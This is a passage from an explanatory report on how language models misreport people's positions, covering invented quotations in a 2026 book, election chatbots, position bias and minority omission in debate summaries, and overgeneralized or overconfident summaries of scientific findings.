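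The study also compared statements from before and after the end of each model's training data. Errors jumped just after that point for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro but not for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The later statements were new, though. When an expert changes their answer to an old question, the change is harder to report correctly because the model can repeat the old answer.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

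When a model relies on the typical view of a group, it can also get that view wrong. Psychologists have found that people judge groups by what sets them apart. For example, about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. This difference makes red hair come to mind easily when people think of the Irish, although most of them don't have it. Similarly, texts about two political parties probably focus on where the parties differ.

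Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether models exaggerate in this way. They used a US election survey in which people placed themselves on scales, most of which ran from 1 to 7. On health insurance, 1 meant a government plan and 7 meant private insurance. Six models, among them GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, then had to place the Democratic and Republican parties on the same scales. The study describes exaggeration with a number γ (gamma):

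reported average of a group = (1 + γ) × its true average − γ × the other group's true average

If γ is 0, the report is accurate. Suppose Republicans actually average 5 and Democrats 3. If γ is 0.25, the model places Republicans at 5.5 and Democrats at 2.5, which widens the gap from 2 points to 3.

The models placed the two parties further apart than the parties' supporters placed themselves. This alone is weak evidence of exaggeration, because a party's platform may really be further from the centre than its average voter. Stronger evidence comes from survey respondents, who also guessed where the parties stood and exaggerated less than the models did. Warning a model about this kind of stereotyping reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it.

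Other models make groups too similar. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had nine models answer as a man or as a woman and rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups. An earlier version of the paper, Neumann and colleagues (2025), compared the gap between the simulated men's and women's ratings with the gap in a small survey of real people. On claims about abortion, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 made the gap 1.14 points too wide, and GPT-4 made it 0.89 points too narrow. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 erred in both directions, making the gap too wide on entertainment and too narrow on LGBTQ issues.

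The 2026 paper also describes a check that needs no survey. If a model estimates that men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 on average and women at 4, its estimate for the average person has to lie between 2 and 4. Neumann and colleagues ran this check on four divisive topics with several wordings of the prompt. Only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and wording gave results compatible with passing the check on at least 80% of the claims.

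A model that accurately reports party positions on health insurance may still misreport them on immigration, and updating the model can change its accuracy on both. Most of the models tested are now old, and the groups studied are far larger than a school of economists. But the finding suggests caution in applying one study's accuracy, such as Claude's 93% on German parties, to another field.

### Invented quotations

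A model that can roughly reproduce someone's views can also write in that person's style. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes an early experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, then showed people Dennett's answer to each question mixed in with four from the model. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have scored 20%, and the researchers had expected the experts to score 80%.

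If experts can mistake an imitation for the real thing about half the time, an editor who finds a quotation plausible has little evidence that it is real. Quoting someone is also a stronger claim than paraphrasing them, because readers take quotation marks to mean that these were the person's exact words.

In May 2026, the media executive Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth. Five days later, a *New York Times* reporter called to ask about a quotation in it. Rosenbaum later counted 26 quotations in the book that did not hold up. Rosenbaum (2026) says in *I wrote The Future of Truth* that the book had more than 400 citations and went through five rounds of editing, with over 4,000 tracked changes.

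The *Times* asked the people quoted, and its report, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI*, describes several different errors:

| Person quoted | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | Swisher never said the words. |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations do not appear in the book they supposedly came from, and Barrett says they are also wrong. |
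| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | The words are real, but they come from a 2023 radio interview and not from the book cited. |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | The first part is accurate. McIntyre did not say the second part in those words. |

Barrett's case is the most serious because the invented words reversed the position. One quotation had Barrett describe emotions as more than "reactions to truth", and the other mentioned "emotional and social signals". Barrett told the *Times* that emotions are not reactions at all, and that signals only become emotional or social when the brain gives them that meaning. The quotations sound like popular psychology, so a typical view may again have replaced an individual one. McIntyre, by contrast, said that the ideas in the flagged passages agreed with his work and that the disputed wording might have been fine without quotation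 marks. The wording could therefore have described his position accurately even though it was false as a quotation.

Rosenbaum says that no AI wrote the book, but that he used AI tools to organize research, summarize documents and refine the language. He says the tools "fixed" some of the quotations during editing. That could easily have happened to McIntyre's quotation, since a model asked to polish a paragraph may reword the quotations too. It explains Barrett's less well, because there seems to have been no original sentence to polish. Broussard's quotation, which has real words but the wrong source, looks more like a research mistake. Rosenbaum told the *Times* in May that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in research, writing and editing, so the errors probably got in at more than one stage.

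Rosenbaum writes that some of the AI tools' mistakes, such as dead links and quotations without a source, were easy to spot in editing, but errors that read smoothly survived. To catch convincing inventions, someone also has to look up each quotation in its source.

Rosenbaum's article contains another example of the problem. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed its reply as a quotation credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The credit is accurate, but a chatbot's account of its maker's position is no more reliable than its account of anyone else's, so a reader who wants to know OpenAI's position needs a statement from OpenAI.

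### How far documents and search help

The obvious remedy is to give the model a document that states the position. The other versions of the test by Peters and colleagues show when this works. Three smaller models judged whether each answer was faithful to the passage, avoided taking sides and expressed the right amount of certainty. The table gives the average scores for the German election.

| What the model received | Average score |
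|---|---|
| A clear passage on the party's position | 97% |
| The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | within 1 point of 97% |
| A passage with an opposing party's position under this party's name | within 1 point of 97% |
| No passage | 86% |
| A vague passage | 85% |
| Two passages that contradict each other | 80% |

These scores don't measure how often the models get positions wrong, and no human checked the judges' work. In the third row, though, the models reported the position given in the passage even when the party actually rejects that position. A clear document evidently overrides memory, which helps only if the search has fetched the right document.

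The models did worse with vague passages. About a quarter of the answers added claims the passage did not support, and about two in five failed to mention that the evidence was unclear. When the passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the first one in the German test, but not in the Dutch one. If an expert has changed their mind, a search might return both the old view and the new one, and the order of the results could determine which the model reports.

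Before the 2025 German election, Dormuth and colleagues tested two public chatbots that find their own source documents. Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE both searched party manifestos, and Wahl.Chat could also search the web. The researchers asked each chatbot where five parties stood on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, using two wordings of each question. Wahl.Chat's answer differed from the party's official one in 25% of cases. In most of these, one answer was neutral and the other definite, but 5.5% of all Wahl.Chat's answers gave the opposite of the party's position.

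WAHLWEISE differed in 54% of cases. This figure includes refusals and replies that it had found no clear position, which the researchers counted as neutral. Its answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When the researchers removed the "neutral" option and asked only whether the party agreed, the answers for 99 of the 190 pairs of party and statement changed from agreement or neutrality to disagreement.

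Wahl.Chat misreported one of the FDP's positions even though its search had found relevant material. The FDP agrees that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat retrieved manifesto material saying that the party favours innovative, climate-friendly heating and is open to different technologies. This did not settle the question, but the model inferred from the general tone that the FDP would oppose fossil-fuel heating. WAHLWEISE made a different kind of error when it reported that the SPD had no clear position on military aid to Ukraine. The SPD's manifesto explicitly supports it, so either the search did not retrieve the passage or the model overlooked it.

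Both tools ran on models that are now old, and Dormuth and colleagues could no longer reproduce some of Wahl.Chat's answers about a week later. The results of Peters and colleagues suggest that current models would handle a clear passage much better. Current models would still have a problem when the manifesto doesn't address the question.

Often the expert has published no view for a model to find. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) used a model to predict how optimistic individual chief financial officers were about the economy, and compared the predictions with the officers' own survey answers. A profile of the officer's company explained about 10% of the variation between officers. Web search results explained about as much, and so did the profile and search results combined. Most finance chiefs have presumably never published their view of the economy, so a search returns facts about the company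 and the model has to guess the officer's view. The same is true of many experts on questions outside their main work. If Duarte has never written about sugar taxes, the accurate answer is that no stated position can be found, even if one would be easy to guess.

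## Speakers and minority views left out of summaries

A model can leave out a speaker or a clearly stated position even when it has the full transcript. This happens mainly for two reasons. Models use some parts of a long text more than others, so they can omit a speaker because of where the speech falls in the transcript. Short summaries also can't include everything, and they favour points made by many people over those made by only one.

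A summary can reasonably leave out some views. If 60 of 300 people want restaurants to replace tips with higher wages and one person wants tips to be tax-free, a sentence about wages describes the views of 60 times as many people as a sentence about taxes. There is no similar reason to leave someone out for speaking twelfth instead of second.

### Lost in the middle

Models tend to make the least use of the middle of a long text, partly because of their design. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed how much each word of the input influences the next word a model writes. Attention copies information only forwards, so the opening words can influence everything after them, and this advantage grows with each layer. Two other features favour the latest words. Each layer preserves a word's existing vector and adds to it,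 and the way models encode word order often gives nearby words more weight. Words in the middle benefit least, so a graph of influence against position is often U-shaped.

Position bias also seems to depend on training. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) found a stronger bias in two base Llama 2 models than in the chatbots built from them. This suggests that the models acquired the bias during their initial training on ordinary text.

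Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, examined whether summaries are also less accurate about the middle of the source material. They matched each summary sentence with the document that supported it best, because comparing the whole summary with each document would confuse accuracy with coverage. If five documents each supply one correct sentence, each document supports only 20% of the summary, although nothing in it is wrong. On four of six collections, including news articles and scientific papers, most models were more faithful to the first and last documents or sections than to those in between. Summaries may therefore give a speaker in the middle of a debate less space and also report what they said less accurately.

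The pattern has exceptions. When summarizing a collection of 100 documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro was most faithful to the documents in the middle. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on sets of short scientific texts reordered by importance, and its faithfulness was 62% with the most important texts in the middle and 68% with them at either end. On sections of full scientific papers, the same reordering changed faithfulness by only about one percentage point.

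Newer models are less affected by a document's position, at least when they only have to find an answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the one document that answered a question at different points among 20. In English, this changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points and DeepSeek-V4's by at most 2.7. Models that reasoned at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

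*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found much larger failures with maths problems surrounded by about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of other text. With the problem in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4% and Kimi k2.5 solved 40%. When the researchers put a second copy of the problem at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their accuracy on problems that appeared only at the end. Summarising a debate is harder than either test in one respect, because the model has to use every part of the text instead of finding one part.

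### Rebuilding speeches from the summary

A name in a summary does not guarantee that readers learn what the person said. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured how much of each speech a reader could recover. They gave a model, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, only the summary of a debate and a speaker's name. It wrote down the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributed to that speaker, and a program compared the result with the real speech. For a summary *D* of a debate with *n* speeches:

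rebuilt speech *k* = *f*(*D*, speaker of speech *k*)

score of *D* = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all *n* speeches, of BERTScore(speech *k*, rebuilt speech *k*)

Here *f* is the rebuilding model. BERTScore, an older measure of similarity, turns each word into a vector that reflects its context, pairs it with the closest word in the other text and averages the similarities. If the summary never mentions a speaker, that speaker's rebuilt speech is empty and scores 0.

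The researchers illustrated the method with three invented speakers. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo would spend the money on pastries. The table compares BERTScore for the whole summary with the new score.

| Summary | Whole summary | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
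| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The paraphrase gets the lowest score on the whole-summary measure, although it is the only one of the last three summaries that reports the debate correctly. The new score puts it slightly ahead of the swap and the omission. At 0.56, the paraphrase is much closer to a reversed position at 0.50 than to the faithful summary at 0.77, which mostly reuses the speakers' own words. A low score can therefore mean that a model left a speaker out, reversed the speaker's position or only reworded it. Comparing speakers within the same summaries is safer than comparing models, because models may paraphrase to different degrees.

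Two checks supported the rebuilding step. Four models each rebuilt 147 speeches, and the scores from any two models had a correlation of at least 0.74. Three experts checked what Qwen3 extracted for 30 speakers and judged 96% of it accurate. So the method reliably finds what a summary attributes to someone, but neither check tested whether BERTScore can distinguish a fair paraphrase from a distortion.

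### Speaking order in the European Parliament

The main study used 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. These debates are old because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts, which the researchers needed to study the effect of language. Five models summarized each debate in four ways, from both the English translation and the original multilingual transcript, for a total of 2,000 summaries. The four ways were:

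- a single prompt with the whole transcript
- the same prompt with an instruction to give all speakers equal attention
- one-level summarizing, in which the model first summarizes each speech under fixed headings, such as issue, position, argument and proposal, and then combines these summaries
- two-level summarizing, which adds a step in between, where the model writes separate summaries of all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals

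To measure the effect of speaking order, the researchers fitted a curve for each model and method. With *x* running from 0 at the start of a debate to 1 at the end, the curve for Claude Sonnet 4 with a single prompt is:

logit(expected score) = −0.174 − 4.410*x* + 3.311*x*²

Using the logit of *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), keeps predicted scores between 0 and 1. The equation gives 0.46 at the start, 0.17 halfway through and 0.22 at the end. The table shows the same calculation for all five models.

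| Model | Single prompt: start, middle, end | Two levels: start, middle, end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

With a single prompt, the Claude models strongly favoured early speakers, while the two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3, favoured the last ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5's scores declined slightly over the debate, with no significant dip in the middle.

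Asking for equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order in any model. But it lowered GPT-5's scores overall, from 0.42 to 0.28 in the middle of a debate, perhaps because GPT-5 mentioned everyone more briefly. Wan and colleagues had slightly more success with instructions to focus on the beginning, middle or end of the input. Their results were erratic, though, and on one collection the instruction to focus on the top documents worked best for the middle ones.

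Two-level summarizing made the scores more even across the debate for every model. For the Claude models, this was partly because the first speakers' scores fell. In Haiku's summaries, the score at the start fell by 0.09, while the score in the middle rose by only 0.03. With only one level, the small models' scores became less even. Phi-4's predicted score at the end of a debate rose to 0.55, while the middle stayed at 0.08.

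Wan and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's summaries became less faithful when it summarized each document separately and then merged the results. Cunningham and colleagues attribute their success with a stepwise method to headings that suit a debate, whereas earlier attempts split texts arbitrarily. The two studies also measured different things. Each extra round of rewriting can introduce errors, even if it helps include more speakers in the final summary. Other stepwise systems query each document separately, as *MODS* (2025) does, or choose a diverse set of points before writing, as in *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025).

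Part of the curve may also reflect speakers' roles rather than when they spoke. European Parliament debates usually open with the member responsible for the report and a representative of the European Commission, followed by spokespeople for the political groups. The first two often reply at the end. A human summarizer might favour the same people because of their roles, but roles can't explain why different models favoured opposite ends of the same debates. Shuffling the speeches before summarizing would separate the effect of role from that of speaking order.

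### Language and party

Speakers of languages other than English also scored lower, especially if their language has few Wikipedia articles. The researchers used the number of articles as a rough measure of how much training text exists in a language. The language effect was smaller than the effect of speaking order. It was clear for the Claude models, and two-level summarizing did not clearly help. In the small models, speeches in the middle scored so low that no difference between languages was visible.

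The researchers expected the official English translations to remove the disadvantage, but it remained. One explanation is that the Parliament often translated through an intermediate language, which lost detail. Another is that the comparison is less reliable, because it matches an English reconstruction against a speech in, say, Estonian, and the software for this works less well in languages with little training text. The result is therefore weaker evidence of omission than the effect of speaking order.

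In summaries by the Claude models, members of left-of-centre parties scored higher than others. Phi-4 showed the same gap, but only with the stepwise methods, because its single-prompt summaries omitted too many people from every party. To find the cause, the researchers split BERTScore into precision, which corresponds to faithfulness, and recall, which corresponds to coverage. Left-of-centre parties had higher recall, so the summaries left out more of what other parties' members said, which is a different error from attributing false views to them.

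The analysis controlled for speaking order but not speech length. If some parties' members gave longer speeches, a summary would include a smaller share of what they said even if the model had no political preference.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) found a different political pattern in news summaries. Thirteen openly available models summarized sets of articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. The summaries gave too little space to centrist views and too much to partisan ones. If that carried over to the sugar-tax debate, Brandt and Chen would be more at risk of getting too little space than Adeyemi and Duarte, who answer with a plain yes and no. However, the study used a small classifier to label each sentence's politics, and centrist sentences may be harder to recognize than partisan ones.

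### When the opposition goes missing

Omissions can also change how much support a proposal seems to have. In a follow-up on two debates, *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) mapped the arguments for and against each provision of a proposal. It then calculated a strength between 0 and 1 for each provision, where 0.5 means the arguments balance.

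One provision asked the Commission and national governments to continue a programme to improve regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the transcript, which indicates slight opposition. In Claude Haiku 4.5's summary it was 0.89, because the summary kept three supporting arguments and only one opposing argument. A summary by the larger Claude Sonnet kept six opposing arguments, and the strength was 0.54.

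Only 19% to 53% of provisions stayed on the same side of 0.5 in the summaries as in the transcripts. These figures overstate the problem, because many provisions started so close to 0.5 that almost any change would count as a failure, as Sonnet's change from 0.47 to 0.54 does. The maps of the arguments are also rough. Haiku 4.5, which drew them, classified 68% of pairs of arguments correctly in a separate test. It counted a remark that Europe must invest in education as support for the programme on regulation. These problems are less likely to explain the rise from 0.47 to 0.89, since most of the critics in Sonnet's summary had no counterpart in Haiku's.

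### Minority views in public consultations

Thousands of people may each write a few sentences in a public consultation, and they should be able to find their views in a summary even if it doesn't name them all. To test whether summaries do this, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a dataset called DeliberationBank. They asked ten questions, on topics such as tipping, tariffs, vaccination and refugees, and collected opinions from 300 people in the United States on each, or 3,000 in total.

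Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers used 80% of these judgments to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. On the other 20%, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. A correlation of 0.48 is still modest, so DeliberationJudge is more useful for averages over many opinions than for any single one.

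Zhu and colleagues used this judge to score 18 models on summaries of 10 to 300 opinions. Overall scores ranged only from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. Models did better on questions where opinions were concentrated, such as one about tipping, than on one about internet influencers, where opinions were scattered.

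To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. The first was people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The second was people whose opinions were unusual according to a program that converted each opinion into a vector and picked out those furthest from their neighbours. On tariffs, the program searched separately among supporters, opponents and undecided people, so it found unusual reasons rather than the side with fewer people.

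| How the minority was defined | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their view was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions that a program found unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The gap is how much lower the minority scored than everyone else on representation. One step on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the largest gap is about two-thirds of a step and the others are at most a third. The differences were small but consistent. Across all ten original questions, opinions that the program classified as unusual scored 0.036 lower on average, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by 0.001.

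The respondents with unusual views and those who felt in the minority were mostly different people. Of all the people in at least one group, fewer than 10% were in both, only slightly more than chance would produce. One respondent who did not feel in the minority made the unusual argument that tariffs were useful because they restarted conversations about race. Another who did feel in the minority wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, a view many others shared. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people who feel outnumbered express themselves less confidently or clearly, which makes their views easier to overlook.

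In a dispute among experts, a minority is usually a recognizable camp with fewer members, and neither definition captures that. If 900 people opposed tariffs and 100 supported them for the usual reasons, the program would not flag the supporters. The judge may also miss an unusual opinion that a summary does include, which would exaggerate the gap.

Zhu and colleagues found no consistent effect of order, even with 1,000 opinions in the input. Huang and colleagues found none in news summaries either, though their inputs were under 5,000 words. Repetition could explain why these results seem to contradict the Parliament study. If an opinion in the middle of the list also appears near the start, the summary can include it even if the model misses the middle. But if the model misses a member of parliament's speech, that member gets no credit when someone else makes the same point. The order of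 speakers may therefore most disadvantage an expert who speaks mid-debate and is the only one to hold a view.

### How to share the space

The Parliament debates had about 25 speeches each. A 300-word summary divided equally among them would give each speech 12 words, enough for a name and a vote but not an argument, so it has to leave speakers out or group them. Whether an omission is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. Readers who want the range of opinion need each distinct position once, but those who want to know what their own representative said need that speaker included, even if ten others made the same point.

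The two main studies reflect these different needs. The Parliament score gives the same weight to omitting a lone dissenter as to omitting a speaker who repeats a colleague. DeliberationJudge can count people as represented when the summary includes their view from someone else. A summary of an expert dispute should pass both kinds of test for a lone dissenter, because that person is the only source of the position. It can safely shorten the list of people who agree.

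How much space each position should get is a separate problem. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) describes two common rules. Equal representation gives every group the same amount of the summary, while proportional representation gives each group the share it has in the source. Suppose ten experts testify about the sugar tax. Adeyemi and six others share one view, while Brandt, Chen and Duarte each hold a different one. Adeyemi's view gets 25% of the summary if space is divided equally among positions, but 70% if it is divided equally among speakers. An instruction to treat all speakers equally therefore produces proportional representation of positions. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023), whose data include US Supreme Court hearings with three to ten speakers, favors following the distribution in the source text, which in a hearing can give more space to whoever talks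 most.

Giving each side space in proportion to its numbers also works badly when one side repeats itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, give an example with twelve product reviews. Eight are positive, four making point A and four making point B. The other four are negative, and each makes a different point (D, E, F or G). A three-sentence summary with A, B and D is proportional, since two-thirds of the reviews and two-thirds of the sentences are positive. But it covers every positive review and only a quarter of the negative ones.

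Their alternative, equal coverage, requires that a sentence of the summary be as likely to cover a review from one group as from another. With *K* groups, let *p* be the average probability that a sentence covers a review, and *p*ₖ the same average for group *k* alone. Then:

unfairness = (1/*K*) × (|*p* − *p*₁| + … + |*p* − *p*ₖ|)

For the summary with A, B and D, *p* is 1/4, and the averages are 1/3 for positive reviews and 1/12 for negative ones, so the unfairness is 1/8. A summary with A, D and E scores 0, because it covers half of each group. It gives the negative side twice as many sentences as the positive side, although there are half as many negative reviews, because the negative reviews raise more varied points. Similarly, a small group of experts who each reject the majority's conclusion for a different reason could need more sentences than the majority. Li and colleagues tested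 13 models, which are now old, and found that almost all tended to over-represent some groups.

When the sources are lopsided, a summary cannot give views both equal space and space in proportion to their coverage, so no instruction can satisfy every rule of fairness. Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of fairness and found that no family of models did well on all of their measures. When they prompted the models for fairer summaries, the summaries from all three families mentioned fewer of the people, organizations and places in the articles. A summary of a disagreement can lose the names of those who hold each view in this way.

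All of these rules divide a summary's space by what is in the source. Two other standards need outside information. Dividing space by support in the field requires a survey or a reliable review, and dividing it by strength of evidence requires a judgment about who is right. Readers who want to know what to believe may welcome that judgment, and a summary without it can create false balance. But if Duarte's view gets one line because the summarizer finds the evidence for it weak, readers may conclude that Duarte said little.

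It helps to decide separately whether to include a position and how much to write about it. Each distinct position can get at least a clause with its holder's name, and the length of the explanation can depend on what the reader needs. A phrase like "seven of the ten witnesses" takes five words and conveys support more precisely than the number of lines given to a position. If there are too many positions to include them all, the summary can state how many speakers it covers and how many it leaves out, so that readers know to look at the transcript.

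## Different positions merged into one

A summary that is too short to cover every speaker separately can group those who agree. If the speakers in a group hold different views, the summary merges their positions.

### How two positions become one

The simplest way to merge two positions is to drop the qualifier that separates them. In the sugar-tax debate, a model could shorten Brandt's position in steps until it seems to match Adeyemi's:

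1. Brandt holds that the tax cuts purchases of sugary drinks, but that nobody has shown it to cut obesity.
2. Brandt holds that the tax cuts purchases of sugary drinks.
3. Brandt holds that the tax works.
4. Adeyemi and Brandt hold that the tax works.

A health minister who read the fourth version would think that both experts expect less obesity, but Brandt has not said that. Each step is still easy to defend. The second version is true but incomplete, "works" is a fair paraphrase if the tax is meant to cut purchases, and the fourth version only joins two sentences that now end the same way.

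Merging also happens when a summary reduces a range of views to yes and no. The four experts give four different answers, but a summary that sorts them into supporters and critics has only two groups. Brandt's remark about purchases fits Adeyemi's position and the remark about obesity fits Duarte's, so the model could put Brandt in either group.

Finally, a summary can combine different reasons for the same conclusion. Suppose Brandt also wants the tax, because fewer sugary drinks mean less tooth decay. "Adeyemi and Brandt both favour the tax" is then accurate, but a trial that found no effect on weight would undermine Adeyemi's case but not Brandt's. After five years, they would also judge the tax by different measures, Adeyemi by people's weight and Brandt by the number of fillings.

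A summary should usually keep two positions separate if some new finding would change one but not the other. If two experts both expect obesity to fall, one by 8% and the other by 9%, most readers lose nothing when a summary groups them.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, trace the problem to a model having to work out what a group of people think as a whole while also putting the result into words. They tested this on film reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics directly opposed each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot. GPT-5 and a mid-sized Qwen model could do both tasks together reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. The study aimed for a short overall verdict, which suits someone choosing a film, but someone reading about an expert dispute needs the separate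 positions, and even a well-balanced verdict could merge them.

Few studies count how often models merge different positions, perhaps because mergers are hard to grade. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), a paper on evaluating summaries, lists "conflation" separately from simple misattribution, as one of the problems that make it hard to tell whether a sentence is faithful. For example, whether Adeyemi and Brandt both hold that the tax works depends on what "works" means. Most of the evidence is therefore about the changes that lead to merging, especially lost qualifiers.

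### Conclusions broader than the source

The largest study of lost qualifiers is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full articles, from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They classified a conclusion as generalized if it did at least one of the following:

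- described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective" (linguists call this a *generic*)
- reported a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- recommended an action

A summary counted as overgeneralized if it contained such a conclusion and its source did not. In one example, the source reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe option for controlling blood sugar in these patients. It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index. The last of these details resembles Brandt's qualifier because it limits what the treatment achieves.

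Across all abstracts and models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. The headline figure, "up to 73%", comes from one model with one prompt. The table gives the results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalized conclusion. Each entry shows how many more of the 100 summaries than of the originals contained one.

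| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |

The request to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse for every model that received it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but they suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make models more likely to produce them, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one.

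Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of 100 clinical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by medical experts for other experts. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries, while the human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. A university press office might have been less careful than these experts. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, which announced the study, says that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but Peters and Chin-Yee counted conclusions that were broader than the source, and a broader conclusion can still be correct.

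Some of the counted changes are also mild. One summary failed because it changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding about weight-loss surgery and cancer. Few readers would mistake one expert's position for another's because of that change.

### Changes in certainty

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and measured how often they changed a claim's certainty, rather than its breadth, when rewriting it. The models paraphrased sentences from research papers and radiology reports, or rewrote them for readers of *The New York Times* or for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then compared the two sentences in each pair, with neither labeled as the original. Its verdicts matched the average human verdict better than a typical individual's did, although people often disagreed about such pairs.

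The largest models still changed the certainty of many scientific claims when rewriting them as news. GPT-5.4 did so in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. The rate for human-written news reports of the same findings was 24%, but the comparison is rough because journalists chose their own content and wording.

Most models overstated the certainty of claims more often than they understated it. GPT-5.4 was an exception in the news task, where it overstated the certainty of 15% of claims and understated that of 31%. Understating certainty can also merge positions, because a less certain version of Duarte's denial sounds like Chen's doubt.

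Four of the five models in the main test strengthened between 50% and 75% of the least certain scientific claims and weakened between 20% and 50% of the most certain ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because a claim at the bottom of a scale can only move up. Even so, a cautious expert and a confident one can sound more alike after rewriting.

The figures were lower for whole documents. When models paraphrased, simplified or summarized 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims they kept, mostly by making them sound more certain. This part of the study is closest to summarizing experts, but Belem and colleagues have not yet checked their document-level measurements against human judgments.

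Repeated paraphrasing can increase the distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% of them after five. Scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round.

Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, which helped only partly. Together, these instructions reduced changes in the news task from 64% to 42%. They also made the models about as likely to weaken a claim as to strengthen it, which removed the overall bias but left many individual claims with the wrong strength.

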